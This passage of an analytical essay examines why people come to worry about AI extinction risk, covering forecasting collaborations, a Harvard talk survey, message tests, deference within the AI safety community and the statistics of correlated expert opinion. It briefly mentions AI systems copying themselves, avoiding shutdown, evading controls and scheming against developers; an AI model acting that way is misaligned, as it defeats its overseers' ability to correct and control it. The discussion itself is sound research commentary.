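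A better-run debate might have changed more minds. Participants argued in comment threads, mostly under anonymous usernames, and one wrote afterwards that such threads had never changed their mind about anything. Karger, who watched the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent but others sounded like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

### Eight weeks with the other side

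In April and May 2023 the institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and on video calls over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

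The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the discussions. Of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to the danger after GPT-4 came out. Someone who looked only at the medians might think the sceptics had persuaded the concerned participants.

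Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. Some of their forecasts were also close. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

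These dates reflect a disagreement about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for forecasting. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight. This disagreement limits how far argument can change minds. Unlike Tallinn, a superforecaster who finds no bug in the reasoning may still object that arguments of this kind have a poor record.

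The sceptics said a demonstration would raise their estimates. Their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at only about 1%. Whether METR would find this was one of the best questions the two groups identified for narrowing their disagreement, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

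Learning whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030 would also move both groups. The institute thinks people would mostly treat a change among peers as a sign of new information, rather than simply conform. That would be a sensible form of deference, but it means that even after eight weeks of argument, participants expected to learn a good deal from their peers' conclusions.

### One evening at Harvard

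Most people in both projects arrived with settled opinions, or at least a good idea of the arguments. A book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 provided a test with a more mixed audience. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

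About 180 people came to the event, and 89 of them answered an anonymous survey both before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. The survey asked them to assume that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the middle answer moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all. Most of the movement came from people who said they had known less about the subject:

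| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

This looks like good evidence that argument persuades newcomers but not veterans. It agrees with the forecasting projects and with Field's randomised readings, which barely moved AI experts. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people impressed by the talk might well have underestimated how much they had known before it. That alone could produce part of the pattern.

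The audience was also self-selected. The newcomers arrived with roughly the same estimates as people who had read a great deal, so something had already brought them to about 50% before they knew the arguments well, perhaps news about AI, films or worried friends. We don't know how the same talk would affect people who would never have attended.

There was also no control group. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard an hour-long talk on the subject and could guess what the speaker hoped for, although anonymity would have reduced the pressure. Nobody asked them again a month later. Soares was also one of the two people who wrote up the results, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the exercise, though his involvement isn't a reason to doubt the numbers.

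Even a perfect survey of that evening couldn't separate the argument's effect from the speaker's, because everyone heard the premises from a fluent author whom Harvard had invited and a physicist had taken seriously for an hour. A listener might have checked each step, or might have thought that a man this calm and well prepared was probably right. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after hearing mainly one side. An equally fluent sceptic might have moved them just as far in the other direction.

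Short texts seem to have similar effects, at least by readers' own account. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. But people tend to say yes when asked whether something has just changed their mind, and three minutes isn't long enough to examine the premises.

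### The same message from someone else

To test the effect of reputation, researchers need to keep the words the same and change the apparent author. The cleanest experiments of this kind are about other subjects, and several found that the messenger mattered less than one might expect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about public policies such as geoengineering and drug imports, with different labels for who wrote them. Labeling the messages as written by AI did not make them less persuasive.

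In another experiment, 955 people each described a conspiracy theory or some other poorly supported belief they held, and an AI system argued against it with facts. Some participants thought they were talking to a human expert, while others knew it was an AI. Confidence in the belief fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

These results favour argument over reputation, but they compare an expert with a machine. They don't show how readers respond when they learn that the author is someone they have long admired or strongly dislike.

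Research on climate change suggests a larger role for reputation. In one experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,545 people, 847 received the usual message about how many climate scientists agree that humans cause climate change. They came to believe the claim more strongly and to think better of the scientists, especially of their skill. Their better opinion of the scientists accounted for up to about 40% of the effect on belief, though that share is an estimate from a statistical model, because researchers can't randomly assign people an opinion of scientists. But two further messages aimed at people's view of the scientists raised belief in climate change still more.

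A messenger's reputation can therefore grow as they use it. Hearing that many scientists agree can make all of them look more competent, which makes the next thing they say more believable. This method would be hard to use honestly for extinction from AI, because the accurate message would be that AI researchers disagree a lot and that their median estimate is 5%.

The closest thing to a messenger test on AI risk is *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the opinion-research firm Engagious. The first version of one message told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Before the second round, the full story emerged about an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. Engagious replaced the three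 names with a simple account of what had happened and why it was worrying, and this had a sizeable persuasive effect.

If the result holds up, a concrete event persuaded people whom three famous executives had not. But the two rounds took place weeks apart, and the news itself may have made people more inclined to worry by the second round. The executives were also an odd choice for a test of reputation, because all three run companies that sell AI. A warning from Hinton, or from a politician whom conservatives like, might have persuaded more people.

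### Extinction or jobs

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, tested framing by varying the danger described in messages that had no speaker. The test used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 1,063 American participants answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages about jobs did best, messages about children were also highly effective, and messages about existential risk came last overall.

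Appeals to consensus, which rely on reputation, also did worse than messages about tangible harm. Describing the risk to jobs or children worked better than saying how many other people were worried about it.

The method forces people to rank messages, so it can't measure whether any message changed a belief. A father may fully accept that AI could cause extinction and still be more likely to sign a petition about the chatbot his daughter uses. Each theme also had only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental-health theme, and three better messages about extinction might have scored higher. Still, the result suggests that the abstract argument, which persuaded Tallinn and interested Karnofsky, is a poor way to get most people to act.

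### Did opinion follow the releases?

If progress in AI is the common cause, opinions should shift soon after striking new systems appear, even among people with no connection to one another. AI researchers' forecasts did shift this way. They expected human-level AI much sooner in AI Impacts' 2023 survey than in its 2022 survey, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two. Thousands of researchers answered, and a few persuasive people could hardly have changed so many forecasts without help from the technology. But the researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction hardly moved, so concern itself did not shift as this explanation predicts.

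It is harder to tell what changed public opinion. Pew recorded a jump in public concern between December 2022 and August 2023. GPT-4 came out in that period, but so did the Future of Life Institute's letter, Hinton's warning and the one-sentence statement, so the two polls aren't enough to separate the effect of the models from the effect of the warnings.

Pew's figure was about the same in June 2025 as in August 2023, although AI had improved enormously in between. If people became more worried each time AI became more capable, the figure should have kept rising. Perhaps people change their minds when they first encounter a chatbot, but not when they encounter a better one. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI has also levelled off, at around 60% since ChatGPT, though they are comparing different surveys. They also found that searches for "AI extinction"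 stayed extremely low through the letter, the statement and the British summit. This is some evidence against the reputation explanation too, since the most famous people were speaking out during those months.

In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected, and by early 2026 they had contributed new results in theoretical physics. Quinnipiac's respondents became more pessimistic over roughly the same months. But it seems unlikely that a mathematics contest made many people worry about their daily lives, and progress alone can't explain the split between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls.

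It will always be hard to tell from dates whether AI releases or warnings changed people's minds, because the releases help to cause the warnings. A language model's explanation of a joke helped to convince Hinton, and his warning then reached people who had never used the model. Progress in AI changed his mind, while his reputation persuaded people who read about him in the newspaper.

### Which explanation fits which audience

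Progress in AI best explains the senior scientists' concern, since Hinton and Bengio did little about the danger until the systems improved. Argument best explains the concern of a small group of early readers such as Tallinn, who took it up before there was much progress to see or anyone famous to follow. Arguments also seem to persuade newcomers who have already shown some interest, at least briefly, but they hardly change the views of forecasters who have studied both sides.

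Reputation seems mostly to have determined which arguments funders and officials considered. Tallinn's reputation led Price to listen to him, while the silence of respected experts held Karnofsky back. This evidence comes from personal histories rather than experiments, so it is weaker than it seems.

Members of the wider public seem to respond to events they can picture and to cues from their own political side. Famous names may matter less to them than the organisers of open letters hoped, though the evidence is a rough comparison by Engagious and some search data. The effect of celebrity endorsements would be worth testing properly before anyone spends more money on them, whether to warn about AI or to dismiss the danger.

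### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would vary all three things at once. Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 adults and give each person one of eight short texts at random. Half the texts set out the premises, and the other half state the conclusion and fill the space with neutral background. Half carry Hinton's name, and the rest carry the name of an unknown researcher. Half describe a recent incident in which an AI system evaded its controls. Hinton and the unknown researcher would both have to agree to sign every version, so that nobody lied to the participants.

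If people mainly defer, Hinton's name should raise concern by about the same amount with or without the premises. If they mainly follow the argument, the premises should raise concern equally under either name. The experiment could also show that the premises persuade people only when someone respected has signed them, which would fit Price's story. That would mean reputation makes people read carefully, which is much better than making them simply agree.

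Suppose about 40% of participants would normally put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. With 2,000 people on each side of a comparison, the researchers could reliably detect a change of about four percentage points from the name, the premises or the incident. Any extra effect from combining them would have to be about twice as large to be detected. The researchers should ask everyone again a month later, and repeat the experiment with AI researchers, who may respond to different things. They should also test the case against worrying, signed by either LeCun or somebody unknown.

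Researchers can test whether the source of a message matters by varying it at random. In 2025 they gave a representative sample of Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, and randomly varied whether the news came from a scientist or a journalist. No experiment can randomise the release of a new model, so to measure its effect a pollster would have to ask the same question every week, starting before anyone knew the release was coming.

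## To whom do people who work on AI risk defer, and is it reasonable?

Many people who work on AI risk have examined the premises for themselves, but they also defer to others, particularly on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. In October 2022, 91 users of two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, answered a survey about whom they deferred to most on timelines. Many people who work on AI safety discuss their ideas on these sites, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong.

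Each respondent gave a first, second and third choice. The two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. In a 2020 report, Cotra had estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train human-level AI, using the brain as a guide to how much they would need. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky.

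The organisers then grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together, along with Cotra's report, which some respondents had named separately. Karnofsky had led the foundation where Cotra worked, and Christiano had advised it. Yudkowsky and his institute formed a second group, and Kokotajlo was in a third by himself. On this view, the five most popular people amount to about three sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

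The organisers warned that the volunteers were probably not typical even of forum users. They also hadn't asked how much weight people gave to each choice. People discussing the results suspected that respondents had overstated their independence, because it is "cool" to have a view of one's own and awkward to admit, even anonymously, to having none. Independent views are also hard to distinguish from borrowed ones. Someone who spent an afternoon changing a few numbers in Cotra's model might sincerely call the result an independent impression, though nearly all of its structure would be Cotra's.

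Deferring to Cotra was sensible in one respect, because she had published her reasoning in enough detail for others to check it. But two months before the survey, she had moved her median forecast for world-transforming AI from about 2050 to about 2040, so anyone still quoting her report's forecast was deferring to a view she no longer held.

### A community with its own forums, funders and training

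Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how people in AI safety come to share ideas, and they call the field an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they examined four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

These activities reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, get career advice from someone who recommends the forums, win a prize for an essay on timelines, take a job at an AI company and then advise the next student. She would never have to convince anyone who thought the whole subject was a mistake. Ahmed and her colleagues describe how the community works, but didn't test whether its members' beliefs are true. Doctors also train, advise and give prizes to each other,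 but they can see whether their patients recover. People who predict a loss of control over AI get much less feedback.

The field is also fairly separate from its closest neighbour, AI ethics, whose researchers study harms such as biased hiring software. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among people who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

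The gap is real but smaller than the first percentage suggests, since about half of the researchers in the network had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller stress that the links between the camps depend on very few people, because 58% of the shortest routes pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. Their count also leaves out forum posts and papers that never went to a conference, where much of the work on existential risk appears.

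Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* is about this missing work. Safety researchers increasingly work at companies and non-profits instead of universities, and publish online without formal review. Much of their money comes from a few donors. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Funders and researchers often share offices, friends and sometimes homes. The testing group METR began as a project of Christiano's research centre, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. (The same foundation is the main funder of *Transformer*, so its money doesn't always buy agreement.)

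These ties could affect what researchers find. *Transformer* quotes a group of scientists who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with research fifty years ago on teaching language to apes. The ape researchers wanted the animals to succeed, and they read too much into the apes' signs. The critics worry that a small, tight-knit group who already expect dangerous AI could over-interpret a chatbot's behavior in the same way. These critics take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it.

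### What insiders reply

Insiders mostly defend the arrangement on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, says that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere, and even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Jacob Hilton, who heads the research centre that Christiano founded, points out that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Peer review in computer science is also poor. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and some hand the job to ChatGPT.

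When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, some gave less flattering reasons. Some told him they didn't know how to write such papers. Another answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That is convenient for the researcher, but it means the colleagues best placed to find a mistake are also the most likely to have made it themselves.

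Some insiders agree with the critics. *The role of academia in AI safety* describes universities as slow, bureaucratic and obsessed with credentials, but argues that the field needs them because they are "how the world perceives science". In early 2026, MacKinlay and Riedel's *An alignment journal coming soon* announced a peer-reviewed journal for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They plan to pay reviewers and print each paper with a reviewer's guide to its main contribution and weaknesses. They hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission.

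The journal should catch more errors than a comment thread, but it will mostly publish theory at first and has no plans yet to publish replications. Its first reviewers will also probably come from the community whose work they judge. One reader complained that even the announcement, with its "key bets", sounded meant for LessWrong. Contact with outsiders is growing in other ways. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety groups, held alongside a major machine-learning conference that July.

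### The arguments a newcomer never hears

Newcomers who distrust famous names may decide to read the arguments and judge them for themselves. The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks this is less independent than it sounds, because a small group of clever people has spent years looking for reasons to expect an AI catastrophe, and no group has put the same effort into looking for reasons not to. People who find the case silly usually move on, while those who find it convincing may spend a career improving it.

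An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and each should double or halve a reader's odds of catastrophe. Starting from even odds, a reader who knew all twenty would end up at 50%. If the community has found nine of the arguments for catastrophe but only three of those against, a careful newcomer will end up at 64 to 1, or about 98%, even though nobody lied to her and she judged every argument she heard correctly.

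One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders have an answer to every common objection and so always seem to win. Having ready answers doesn't show that someone is wrong, since biologists have similar lists of answers to creationists. Sempere also noticed that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. He suspects social pressure, because separating people from their usual surroundings makes them more open to new ideas, whether true or false.

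A reader more worried than Sempere replied that the field is old enough for people to have found most of the important arguments on both sides. The reader also thought social pressure against the concern was stronger in the rest of society, where the idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction. Both replies have some force. A student in an engineering department that laughs at Ng's joke about Mars will also hear only a selection of the arguments, and perhaps nobody there has bothered to learn the other side's best ones. But the first reply depends on sceptics having searched hard for arguments, and the reader conceded that their efforts had been shallower.

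### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman suggests that a novice judge rival experts by their arguments, support from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. He grants that a novice usually can't check an expert's technical premises. But the novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more.

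Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can identify experts by watching them debate. A well-prepared debater can sound better than a real expert, as happens in arguments about climate change. Sempere's point makes this problem worse for AI risk. Yudkowsky and his colleagues have been answering objections for more than twenty years, so a machine-learning professor who first encounters their arguments in a public debate may do badly even if right.

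Levy also doubts that a novice can tell whether experts who agree are independent enough for their agreement to count. Scientists constantly rely on one another, and are usually right to. A biologist, for example, accepts the theory of evolution without having tested most of it. Telling reasonable reliance from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field, which a novice lacks.

Interests are easier to see. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research, which found that 38% of papers funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In AI, people on both sides have something to gain. A company's researchers may own shares in it, while a safety charity would struggle to raise money if donors stopped worrying. Goldman warns that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, which is harder for an outsider to spot than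 one person's salary.

People who ignored every source with an interest in AI would have little safety research left to read. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their work on safety and reliability than any of the leading American universities it tracked. It is better to ask which conclusions a source's interest favors. A former OpenAI researcher told *Transformer* that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If that is accurate, a worrying result that a company publishes deserves more trust than a reassuring one.

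Levy concludes that people use such tests to extend the trust they already have, not to decide from scratch whom to trust. Someone who trusts LessWrong will hear Christiano praised there and take that as an expert appraisal, while someone who trusts a machine-learning department may hear the same praise for LeCun. Both have applied Goldman's test correctly, and they still disagree. Levy accepts that the tests screen out some bad advice, but they help least when someone starts out trusting the wrong people.

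### Whose subject is AI risk?

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert in one field makes confident judgements in another. The minister's physicist, who advised her on AI because his advice about a reactor had been good, did this. Ballantyne's examples include Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassers may keep the confidence they earned in their own field without knowing enough about the new one to notice their mistakes.

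Accusing someone of trespassing on AI risk requires knowing whose field it is. Ballantyne points out that some questions need evidence and methods from several fields. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is one of those questions.

| Part of the question | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|
| How quickly will AI improve? | Machine-learning researchers, chip engineers, economists, forecasters |
| Will trained systems pursue goals that nobody intended? | People who train, test and examine models |
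| Could such a system take power from people? | Specialists in computer security, weapons and biology |
| Would companies and governments stop it in time? | Political scientists, regulators, historians |

Nobody is an expert on every row. Hinton and LeCun know far more than most people about the first two, but Hinton's figure for the chance of a catastrophe and LeCun's view that there is little to fear also depend on the last two. Yudkowsky has no formal qualifications in any of these fields, though he has thought about how they fit together for longer than almost anyone. Credentials are therefore a weak guide here, including in his case. A degree mostly shows, as Goldman notes, that established experts found a student competent in their own methods, and no established body of experts covers the whole question.

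Anyone who answers a question like this has to make judgments outside their own field, which is a reason to be less confident rather than to keep quiet. It also suggests deferring to different people on different parts of the question, such as an engineer on whether training can produce hidden goals and a security specialist on whether a company would notice a stolen model. One person's overall estimate deserves less trust than their opinion on the part they specialize in.

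### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In spring 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". It contained few new arguments but caused a great stir and badly frightened some readers. Ben Garfinkel, who put existential risk from AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage, thought many of them were deferring to Yudkowsky's reputation. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's probabilities no more weight than those of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

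His argument relies on the last of Goldman's tests, track record. He gave six examples:

| Period | What Yudkowsky thought or did | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the default result | It didn't happen |
| 2001 | Expected his small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't happen |
| 2008 | Argued that a few programmers with little computing power could find the key insight and build an AI that rapidly rewrote itself | Progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data |
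| Early 2010s | Put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% and wrote as if the case was close to proven | The case had important gaps, and relied on a very sudden jump in ability |
| Mid-2010s | Drew conclusions about advanced AI from theorems about consistent choices | Later critics found that the theorems imply little about how AI will behave |
| By 2022 | Wrote as if he had an excellent forecasting record | He had not publicly taken these mistakes into account |

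Garfinkel counts only the first two examples as clear failures. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished the essay on nanotechnology, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel still counts the essay because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's later prediction about AI. The third example, from a debate with Robin Hanson, is partly settled. Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about computing power when he described a "brain in a box in a basement", but nobody yet knows how suddenly AI could improve once it does most of its own research. Hanson also made a poor judgment in that debate when he praised an attempt to build AI by typing in common-sense facts by hand.

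Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Six mistakes would be damning if Yudkowsky had made ten bold predictions but not if he had made a hundred, and nobody had counted his predictions. Goldman's test also requires a comparison with other experts, which Garfinkel didn't attempt.

### What the critics said, and what Garfinkel changed

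Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the main objection. He argued that most people in the field have no embarrassing predictions because they have never predicted anything important, and that for someone who opens up a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo also thought that judging people by their track records would punish those who report their independent impressions. Someone who always moves towards the average view will seldom look foolish, but if everyone did that, nobody would contribute anything new.

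Ngo cited the effective altruism community's strong move towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years as better evidence of Yudkowsky's judgement. This evidence is weaker than Ngo suggests. Members of that community had been reading Yudkowsky and his admirers throughout, so their agreement is partly a result of his influence. Agreement from people who had never read him would be stronger evidence.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought this rarely affected decisions. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed and gave the example of work to prevent extinction from an engineered disease, which matters only if people survive AI. Shah took Yudkowsky's chance of doom from AI to be about 99.99%, which would leave that work with a ten-thousandth of the value it would have if AI posed no such risk. A 50% chance of doom would leave it with half.

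Ngo replied that no sensible person would accept Yudkowsky's estimates without adjusting them. Suppose a project is worthwhile only if certain claims of Yudkowsky's are true, and he gives them a 90% probability while everyone else gives them 10%. A funder who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be could halve his estimate to 45%, then give it 30% of the weight and everyone else's 70%. The result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. That is double what the funder would get by ignoring Yudkowsky, which Ngo considered a small difference in a field this uncertain.

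The same method reduces the effect in Shah's example. A funder who gives 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's 99.99% chance of catastrophe and the rest to a 50% chance puts the chance of surviving AI at about 35% instead of 50%, so the work on disease loses less than a third of its value. Ngo is therefore right about people who defer a little. But Garfinkel was worried about newcomers who defer almost completely, and for them Shah's factor of thousands is closer to the truth.

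It is unclear how many such newcomers there were. In the survey four months later, respondents named Cotra at least twice as often as Yudkowsky. But the organisers asked about timelines rather than the chance of catastrophe, and Yudkowsky may have influenced some of the people respondents named.

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he had not supported his main claim well enough, because he had given some reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's estimates without properly weighing them against Yudkowsky's long experience. He had at first wanted to show that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When he realised that he couldn't defend this, he kept the examples that had come to mind. He thought he might drop the example about theorems, because readers had suggested a more charitable interpretation. He clarified that he was claiming only that Yudkowsky had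 been too sure at the time of a sudden jump in AI's abilities, not that there was a consensus against one.

He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic predictions. He said that many people write a silly essay at school, but very few decide by their early twenties that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and start an organisation to stop it.

### Finding an idea and judging its probability

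Ngo and Garfinkel disagreed less than they seemed to, because they were discussing different kinds of trust. Ngo mostly meant trusting Yudkowsky to find ideas worth taking seriously, and Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually good at that. Garfinkel meant trusting Yudkowsky's probability estimates. He observed that the first person to suspect that a virus escaped from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did.

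Pioneers may be worse judges because they become attached to their theories. They may also have been early because they needed less evidence than other people to be convinced, which would make them early to accept false ideas too. Garfinkel thinks that people who started as sceptics and were later persuaded, such as Karnofsky, have at least shown that they can change their minds. But pioneers have had longer to think about the subject, and Garfinkel would still give their views some extra weight if all else were equal.

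Ngo would not separate the two kinds of trust so neatly. Someone who takes the importance of AI from Yudkowsky but the usefulness of safety research from a more hopeful expert may end up with a combination that neither of them believes. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is enormous and also that most existing research will do nothing to reduce it. Ngo therefore prefers to give weight to a whole worldview. This is a good warning for anyone who defers to different people on different parts of the question, but a funder can check that borrowed beliefs fit together and still discount Yudkowsky's 99.99% confidence.

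For the probability itself, Garfinkel suggested relying on the average estimate among clever people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He admitted that this average may be too high, since people who find the risk implausible seldom spend that time. One reader of Sempere's essay allowed for this by deferring "at a discount". This reader found the worried experts' arguments persuasive and reached a fairly high estimate, then reduced it to about 5% because of the kinds of bias Sempere describes. The reader added that if newcomers routinely discount what they hear, an expert who wants them to believe 10% has a reason to say 50%. Another reader thought that experts could be tempted to exaggerate like this but saw no sign that they were.

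## How much evidence do many agreeing experts provide?

Garfinkel's suggestion to rely on the average view of clever, well-informed people draws on the old idea that a group can judge better than its members. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of it in 1785. Suppose each juror has the same chance, above 50%, of reaching the correct verdict. Suppose also that the verdicts are independent, so that one juror's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Then as the jury grows, a majority vote becomes more likely to be right, and the chance approaches 100%.

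A jury's accuracy rises quickly with its size. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right 65% of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75%, and a jury of 101 is right 98%. If experts on AI were like these jurors, the 350 people who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 would have come close to settling the matter.

### Why separate people make the same mistakes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people's opinions may not be independent even if they never influence each other. Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses. They may also share a language and a way of reasoning, and sit in the same hot, noisy courtroom. If a witness lies convincingly, many of them will reach the same wrong verdict.

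Barnett gives an example about working out the sex of chickens. Millions of people judge by how a chicken struts, and a woman called Dawn judges by how it moves its head. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, the chances are about even, because only two methods were used and they are equally reliable. The millions may never have met, but anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

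More jurors can't make up for misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of trials, and each juror then has a 75% chance of being right. In the other 20%, it points the wrong way, and each juror has only a 25% chance. A single juror will be right in 65% of trials. Adding jurors raises the jury's accuracy towards 80% but no higher, because a huge jury will get nearly all the straightforward trials right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

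Evidence about advanced AI could mislead in the same way, since researchers can study only the systems that exist. If today's systems are a poor guide to more capable ones, the researchers who know today's systems best may all be too worried, or may all be too relaxed.

Condorcet also assumed that the jurors were equally able. If a specialist who is right 80% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 74% of the time, so the specialist would do better alone. Adding celebrities to a petition started by scientists may bring it attention, but doesn't make it a better guide to the science.

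### Counting overlapping opinions

The evidence lost to overlap is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates, such as forecasts of the year in which AI will be able to do every job better than people. Suppose n researchers each forecast that year. Each forecast is the true year plus an error, which is as likely to make the forecast too early as too late. The average squared error, or variance, is σ² for everyone. The correlation between any two researchers' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

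Averaging the forecasts averages the errors, so the group's error is the sum of the individual errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n squared errors, which are each σ² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, which are each ρσ² on average. Dividing by n² gives:

variance of the group's error = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For k fully independent researchers, the variance would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent opinions, which is the number of fully independent opinions that would be as informative as the larger group:

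k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 10 people | 350 people | 31,810 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 350 | 31,810 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 78 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

So the opinions of 350 people count as about 10 independent opinions if ρ is 0.1, and about three if it is 0.3. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many people join. The last column uses the number of people who signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter. At either of the higher correlations, the signatories provide hardly more evidence than the 350 people do.

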